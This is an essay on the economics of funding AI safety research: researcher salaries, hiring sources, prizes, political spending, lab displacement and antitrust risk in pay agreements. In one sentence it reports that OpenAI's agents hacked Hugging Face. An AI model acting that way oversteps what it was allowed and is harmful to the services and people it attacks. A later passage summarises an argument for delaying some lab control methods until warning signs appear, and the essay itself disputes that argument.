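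The burden is much heavier for people on lower pay. A $21,000 raise is about 5% for someone who earns METR's midpoint and 21% for an office manager on $100,000. A fellow who comes to Berkeley for three months on a stipend may be unable to absorb the cost. An organisation that sets research salaries by what the labs pay might not raise them when rents go up, because the labs' salaries already reflect local living costs, but it would still have to help its lower-paid staff.

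Safety organisations employ too few people to affect rents in the Bay Area or London, so rent increases there are also imported inflation. Rents may rise further once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares in 2027, because some will want to buy houses in the neighbourhoods where safety researchers are looking for apartments.

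## Ways of spending that add work at a lower price

When a safety nonprofit hires a researcher, the field gains between zero and one additional researchers, depending on what that person would otherwise have done.

If a new hire comes from another safety nonprofit, the field gains only the work of whoever replaces them there, if anyone does. Someone from a lab's safety team was already doing safety work, so hiring them mainly changes their employer, though they may now be freer to publish results that embarrass a lab. Someone who leaves capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) adds safety work even if the total number of AI researchers is fixed. A student or an engineer from another industry adds safety work and also increases that total.

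### The cost of an added researcher-year

The table below estimates what safety donors pay for each additional researcher-year, by kind of hire. A researcher-year is the work an established safety researcher does in a year. The salaries are in line with those advertised in 2026, but the other assumptions are guesses, and the costs exclude payroll taxes and benefits.

- The nonprofit researcher earned $360,000 and moves for $400,000. The old employer can't find a replacement and spends the saved salary on other safety work.
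- The lab safety researcher accepts $500,000. Half the time, the lab fills the vacancy with someone who wasn't working on safety.
- The capabilities researcher costs $750,000 and gets 80% as much done as an established safety researcher.
- The engineer from another industry costs $350,000 and gets 75% as much done, after subtracting the time that colleagues spend helping.
- A fellowship costs $60,000 per person, and half of its fellows take safety jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. Over four years that comes to $30,000 a year for each added junior, who earns $200,000, gets half as much done as an established researcher and takes up a sixth of a supervisor's time.

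| Where the hire comes from | Cost to donors per year | Researcher-years added | Cost per added researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another safety nonprofit | $40,000 | 0 | No work added |
| A lab's safety team | $500,000 | 0.50 | $1,000,000 |
| Capabilities research | $750,000 | 0.80 | $938,000 |
| Another industry | $350,000 | 0.75 | $467,000 |
| A fellowship | $230,000 | 0.33 | $690,000 |

The order changes easily with the assumptions. The hire from the lab's safety team costs $500,000 per added researcher-year if the lab always fills the vacancy from outside the safety field, but adds nothing except independence if it never does. The figure for fellows is the least certain. A junior who improves until they get 75% as much done costs $394,000, while one who needs a third of a supervisor's time costs $1.38 million.

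The calculation also treats all research as equally valuable. A senior person who starts a promising new line of research may be worth several people who run experiments for someone else, which is the best reason to consider the expensive rows.

### Large packages for senior researchers

The June 2026 proposal in The Counterfactual was for safety groups to offer senior capabilities researchers $500,000 to $1 million a year, which is what most of them already earn. The aim is to use high pay to hire researchers away from the labs, as the labs hired them away from universities by paying up to five times as much. Hiring 100 of them at $750,000 each would cost $75 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient Giving's technical team granted in 2025.

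Some of the researchers hired with these packages would have come for less. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction, and nobody had to offer him a package to leave. Suppose ten researchers come at $750,000 each, and four of them would have come at $400,000. Hiring all ten costs $7.5 million, while hiring only those four would have cost $1.6 million, so the other six add $5.9 million, or about $983,000 each.

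Existing staff may also want raises. If a nonprofit that pays 20 researchers $400,000 each gives them all 10% more after hiring someone at $750,000, the hire costs $1.55 million a year and the cost per added researcher-year rises to $1.94 million. A new organisation staffed entirely by people from the labs would avoid this, but it would have little experience of safety research.

The lab will also hire someone else, so a donor shouldn't expect the packages to slow capabilities research much. People also move in the other direction. Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He explains the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

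The packages look best for a handful of people who could lead a team, and much worse as a general pay scale.

### Training and mentoring

Romer's advice to pay to increase the number of scientists, instead of bidding for existing ones, only partly applies to AI safety, because the field has plenty of junior researchers and too few people to supervise them. More fellowships of the usual kind would mostly increase the number of people competing for jobs.

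Spending on supervision would add more work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, points out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. If so, more people could supervise than the number of well-known researchers suggests, and some who now do middling research could be more useful managing others. The safest test would be to raise research managers' pay at one or two organisations and see who applies.

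Several cheap measures would help employers make better use of the people already available. The hiring managers whom MATS Research interviewed wanted mentors to give every fellow a structured evaluation, since academics praise everyone in ordinary references. Some also suggested four-week work trials, which would let a programme assess four or five times as many candidates but produce little research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that fellowships send applicants they narrowly reject straight to the interview stage of similar programmes. The Counterfactual proposes paying staff within fellowships to place graduates in jobs.

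Better information about candidates may free up some of supervisors' time, because a bad hire takes up a lot of it, though none of this increases the number of supervisors.

### Cheaper cities and other professions

Hiring in London doesn't save much. The midpoint of MATS's salary range for research managers there is about $142,000, only 9% below Berkeley's, and the labs hire in London too. Savings are larger in cities where no frontier lab has an office. If a researcher in one of those cities earns $150,000 and gets two-thirds as much done because experienced colleagues are far away, the equivalent of a full researcher-year costs $225,000, less than half the lowest cost in the table.

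Some people outside the US and Europe are already looking for AI safety work. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in those two regions, and that the few open to applicants from elsewhere are for technical people. The main objection to hiring in cheaper cities is that the best researchers may soon leave for a lab in an expensive one, after the nonprofit has paid to train them. Policy jobs are harder to move because the work often has to happen in Washington or Brussels, and some posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

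Experienced people from other professions were the cheapest source in the example, and several small organisations, such as Successif and High Impact Professionals, already advise them. A good head of operations can enable an organisation to take on several more researchers. However, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nonprofits usually have to choose between juniors who care about the mission and seniors who don't. They can hire accountants and lawyers from any field, but they want people who run research programmes to know AI safety already.

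It isn't clear how much of this caution is justified. A public health worker who commented on *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* described feedback that such people are too "rule-bound", although public health staff often have to act quickly on poor information. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* attributed the strong preference for insiders to the tribalism of a young community. If employers turn these candidates away out of habit, a donor who pays for more recruitment will only produce more rejections. The donor would do better to pay for a six-month placement, which gives the employer a cheap way to test its doubts.

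### Prizes

The Counterfactual also suggests billion-dollar prizes for solving key technical problems. Prizes suit a donor with too much money and too few grantmakers, because nobody has to choose the winner in advance and people whom no grantmaker has heard of can enter.

The usual example of a successful prize is the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft. Twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million, or over ten dollars for every dollar of prize money, before one won in 2004. The average team spent about $3.8 million for a one-in-26 chance at $10 million, worth roughly $385,000, so the teams must have also been after something else, such as publicity or a place in a future space industry. Safety research offers less of both, so a safety prize would probably attract less outside money.

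A prize also adds no work if the competitors are existing safety researchers who drop their other projects. It needs a clear criterion for winning, such as reaching space twice, and much safety research has no such criterion. A small nonprofit can't pay salaries for three years in the hope of winning, but a lab can, and it might win with work it would have done anyway.

Smaller payments for results that are easy to check, such as repeating a published experiment, avoid most of these problems. They won't absorb billions.

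### Media and political campaigns

Safety groups are small buyers of advertising, film production and campaign staff, so they can spend a lot in these markets without raising prices. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs about $10 million, as much as the annual salaries of 25 researchers at METR's midpoint. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion, so an extra $100 million from AI safety donors would make little difference to what a television station charges.

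The Counterfactual argues that billions should go to political advocacy for AI safety. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. Most Americans favour safety rules for AI, but in a spring 2026 poll of young voters and the wider electorate, only 24% considered AI an important issue, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

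Stable prices don't guarantee results, though. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews, sold roughly 64,000 tickets in the US. The newsletter blames poor distribution and contrasts the film with *The Social Dilemma*, which reached 100 million households through Netflix. That may be right, but perhaps few people wanted to watch a film about AI risk.

If safety donors spend more on lobbying, technology companies will probably do the same, and each side may cancel out part of the other's spending. US charities can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so much of the money in donor-advised funds can't go to election campaigns. People who understand both AI policy and politics well enough to direct a campaign are as scarce as senior researchers, so donors could bid up their pay even while airtime stays cheap.

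### Work that a lab would have paid for

All the estimates so far assume that a new hire at a nonprofit doesn't change what the labs do. The essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) disputes this. It argues that a lab benefits commercially from some safety work, because harmful models damage its brand and lead to lawsuits and regulation. The lab therefore spends on safety until another dollar there earns as much as another dollar spent on capabilities.

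When a donor pays for work that a lab can use, the lab may do less safety work itself. Suppose a lab wants the output of 100 safety researchers, and a donor funds ten researchers at a nonprofit whose published methods replace the work of ten lab researchers. If the lab then employs only 90 of its own and spends the savings on capabilities, the donor has paid ten salaries without increasing the total amount of safety work.

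In practice, a lab might have done only part of the work anyway. If that part is a fraction d, the cost per added researcher-year is the cost per funded researcher-year divided by 1 − d. A hire who costs $500,000 a year therefore costs $1 million per added researcher-year at d = 0.5 and $5 million at d = 0.9.

The essay came out shortly after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (see Huo 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). The essay argues that labs have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since the hack, so d has gone up.

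The essay also makes a more contentious argument. Visible incidents alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. As incidents become rarer, both the alarm and the effort fall, so a donor who pays to prevent small incidents may only delay the reaction. The essay even suggests that labs shouldn't yet adopt some methods for controlling their models, so that warning signs appear while models are still too weak to take over. This relies on governments reacting well and incidents staying small, and neither is safe to assume.

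The essay concedes that until recently labs had little commercial reason to do work relevant to extinction, so past donations probably displaced little work that labs would have funded themselves. It also concedes that some labs may fund safety for its own sake, and that people who care about the risk may do better work than people who only want good scores on a safety test, whoever pays them.

A lab can't produce an independent assessment of itself, so METR's tests don't replace the lab's own. A lab also considers only its own benefit, so it will neglect research that would help all its competitors equally. A new method developed outside a lab may even lead it to hire more safety staff, because each of them can now achieve more. If a lab has money for safety posts but can't fill them, as seems likely for senior ones, a researcher trained with a donor's money adds to the total amount of safety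 work wherever they work.

Nobody has measured d, and it surely differs by project. It should be high for work that makes today's chatbots follow instructions, and low for work on checking compliance with an AI treaty, which no lab needs for its products. The essay recommends this treaty work, along with ambitious alignment research and political advocacy.

By the same argument, if a lab decides how much safety work it wants on commercial grounds, it will replace any safety researcher a nonprofit hires away. This favours donors, because it makes the second row of the table cheaper than it looks, provided the lab doesn't hire the replacement from another nonprofit.

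Donors can also leave commercially useful work to companies that sell it. *AI safety needs startups* argues that paying customers show whether a safety product is useful, whereas a nonprofit can survive for years by persuading grantmakers. The post acknowledges that many nonprofits do critical work that is hard to sell. These nonprofits are better candidates for grants, since nobody else is likely to pay for their work.

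### Agreements on pay

If safety nonprofits push up each other's salaries, they could agree to stop. *Jobs at EA organizations are overpaid, here is why* proposes that grantmakers set one salary formula for everyone they fund, or that organisations adopt a common formula themselves. Critics replied in the comments that many staff could earn more as software engineers or consultants, and that an organisation loses more by failing to hire such people than it saves by paying committed staff less.

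The legal objection is more serious. According to *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025), from the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), employers who compete for the same workers may commit a crime if they agree on pay. They don't have to agree on an exact salary; a range, a ceiling, a starting point or a shared benchmark can be enough. An unspoken understanding counts, even if it never lowers anyone's pay. Promising not to hire, or even contact, each other's staff may also be a crime.

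Republican members of the FTC voted against the guidelines, but the agencies had not withdrawn them by January 2026, according to the law firm WSGR. In April 2025 a Nevada jury convicted a home-health executive of conspiring to hold down the wages of nurses and other clinicians, the first such criminal verdict the DOJ has won. He was sentenced to 40 months in custody. The agencies are also considering new guidance on how competitors may work together. They asked for public comments in February, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

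Technology companies have previously agreed not to recruit each other's employees. In *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy*, Posner and Zheng (2025) estimate that such agreements among more than forty firms, including Apple and Google, cost employees $3.1 billion in wages.

Being a charity isn't a defence to an antitrust claim. Hovenkamp (2026) mentions in *Antitrust and Worker Welfare* that the Supreme Court struck down colleges' agreements to limit what student athletes receive. A 2021 presentation by NALP, an association for legal recruitment, quotes a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division as saying that even the "loftiest" motives do not excuse collusion.

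Sharing salary data can be legal, but under the guidelines, exchanging sensitive pay information may break the law if it is likely to hold wages down, even when a third party collects the data. In Britain, sports broadcasters paid £4.2 million in fines in 2025 after some had compared freelancers' day rates to "avoid getting into a bidding war". Safety nonprofits worried about rising salaries might give a very similar reason for comparing pay.

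Charities do compare how they set salaries. Animal Charity Evaluators, for example, surveyed similar organisations about this. Form 990s and job advertisements are safer to use because they are public, though charities that agreed to follow them would still be agreeing on pay.

Better salary data could also raise pay. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* cites a study of over 27,000 US nonprofits, which found that chief executives' pay depends heavily on what organisations of similar size pay and only slightly on performance. For example, five nonprofits might pay $200,000, $220,000, $240,000, $260,000 and $280,000. If the two lowest-paying see these figures and raise their pay to the median, average pay rises by 5% without adding anyone to the field.

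A single funder that sets its own limit on the salaries it will pay for probably faces less legal risk than employers who agree on pay with each other, because US courts usually judge restrictions between a buyer and its supplier by their effects. The funder would still need a lawyer, especially if several funders wanted to use the same scale. A cap would also drive some researchers away. If the supply elasticity is 2, cutting pay by 10% loses 19% of them, and many of those would go to the labs.

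### Paying, waiting or training first

If the cost per researcher rises by 40% and each researcher gets the same amount done, a dollar buys about 29% less work. If the more expensive researchers get 20% more done, the fall is only 14%. If only staff costs rise by 40% and output stays the same, the fall is about 25% for an organisation with MIRI's old mix of spending and 13% for one with Redwood's.

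Whether a funder should still pay depends on how good the grant was before costs rose. A project that was worth three times its cost is now worth 2.1 times its cost and still merits funding, but one that was worth 1.3 times its cost is now worth only 0.93 times, and the funder should drop it. Funders should therefore respond to higher salaries by changing which grants they make, and perhaps by moving some money from junior posts to compute or AI agents, before they reduce their total giving.

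Waiting makes sense if the high price is temporary. Suppose a researcher-year costs $560,000 today and will cost $450,000 next year, after the first rush of new money. The same grant would then buy 24% more work, so waiting is better as long as a year of research done next year is worth at least 80% as much as one done now. People who expect very powerful AI within two or three years will doubt that it is. There is also little reason to expect prices to fall if the labs' demand caused the increase, since that demand won't ease just because donors wait.

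The third option is to spend first on increasing the supply of researchers. A funder with $10 million a year for three years can hire at $560,000 per researcher-year and get about 54 researcher-years. If it instead spends $3 million of the first year's money on training and supervisors, it can still pay for 12.5 researcher-years that year. To get more researcher-years in total, it then has to bring the cost of each below about $487,000 in the other two years, a drop of 13%.

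Training programs can't add enough general machine-learning engineers to lower the cost of hiring them, but a few dozen additional people could make a difference for specialists whom only safety groups want. Training also works better when several funders share the cost, because a funder that pays alone lowers hiring costs for all the others and recovers only part of the benefit.

Grantmakers are one such group of specialists. Only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and Coefficient Giving's technical team had three investigators directing $140 million in 2025, or $47 million each. An investigator paid $300,000 costs 0.6% of the money they direct, so even doubling that salary would be easily justified if it led to slightly better grants. Foundations may find it harder to train new investigators fast enough. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, grew from four grantmakers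 to ten in a year, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* tentatively suggests that growing much faster would lower the quality of decisions. The candidates with the best judgement are often senior researchers, and hiring them as grantmakers leaves research teams short of supervisors.
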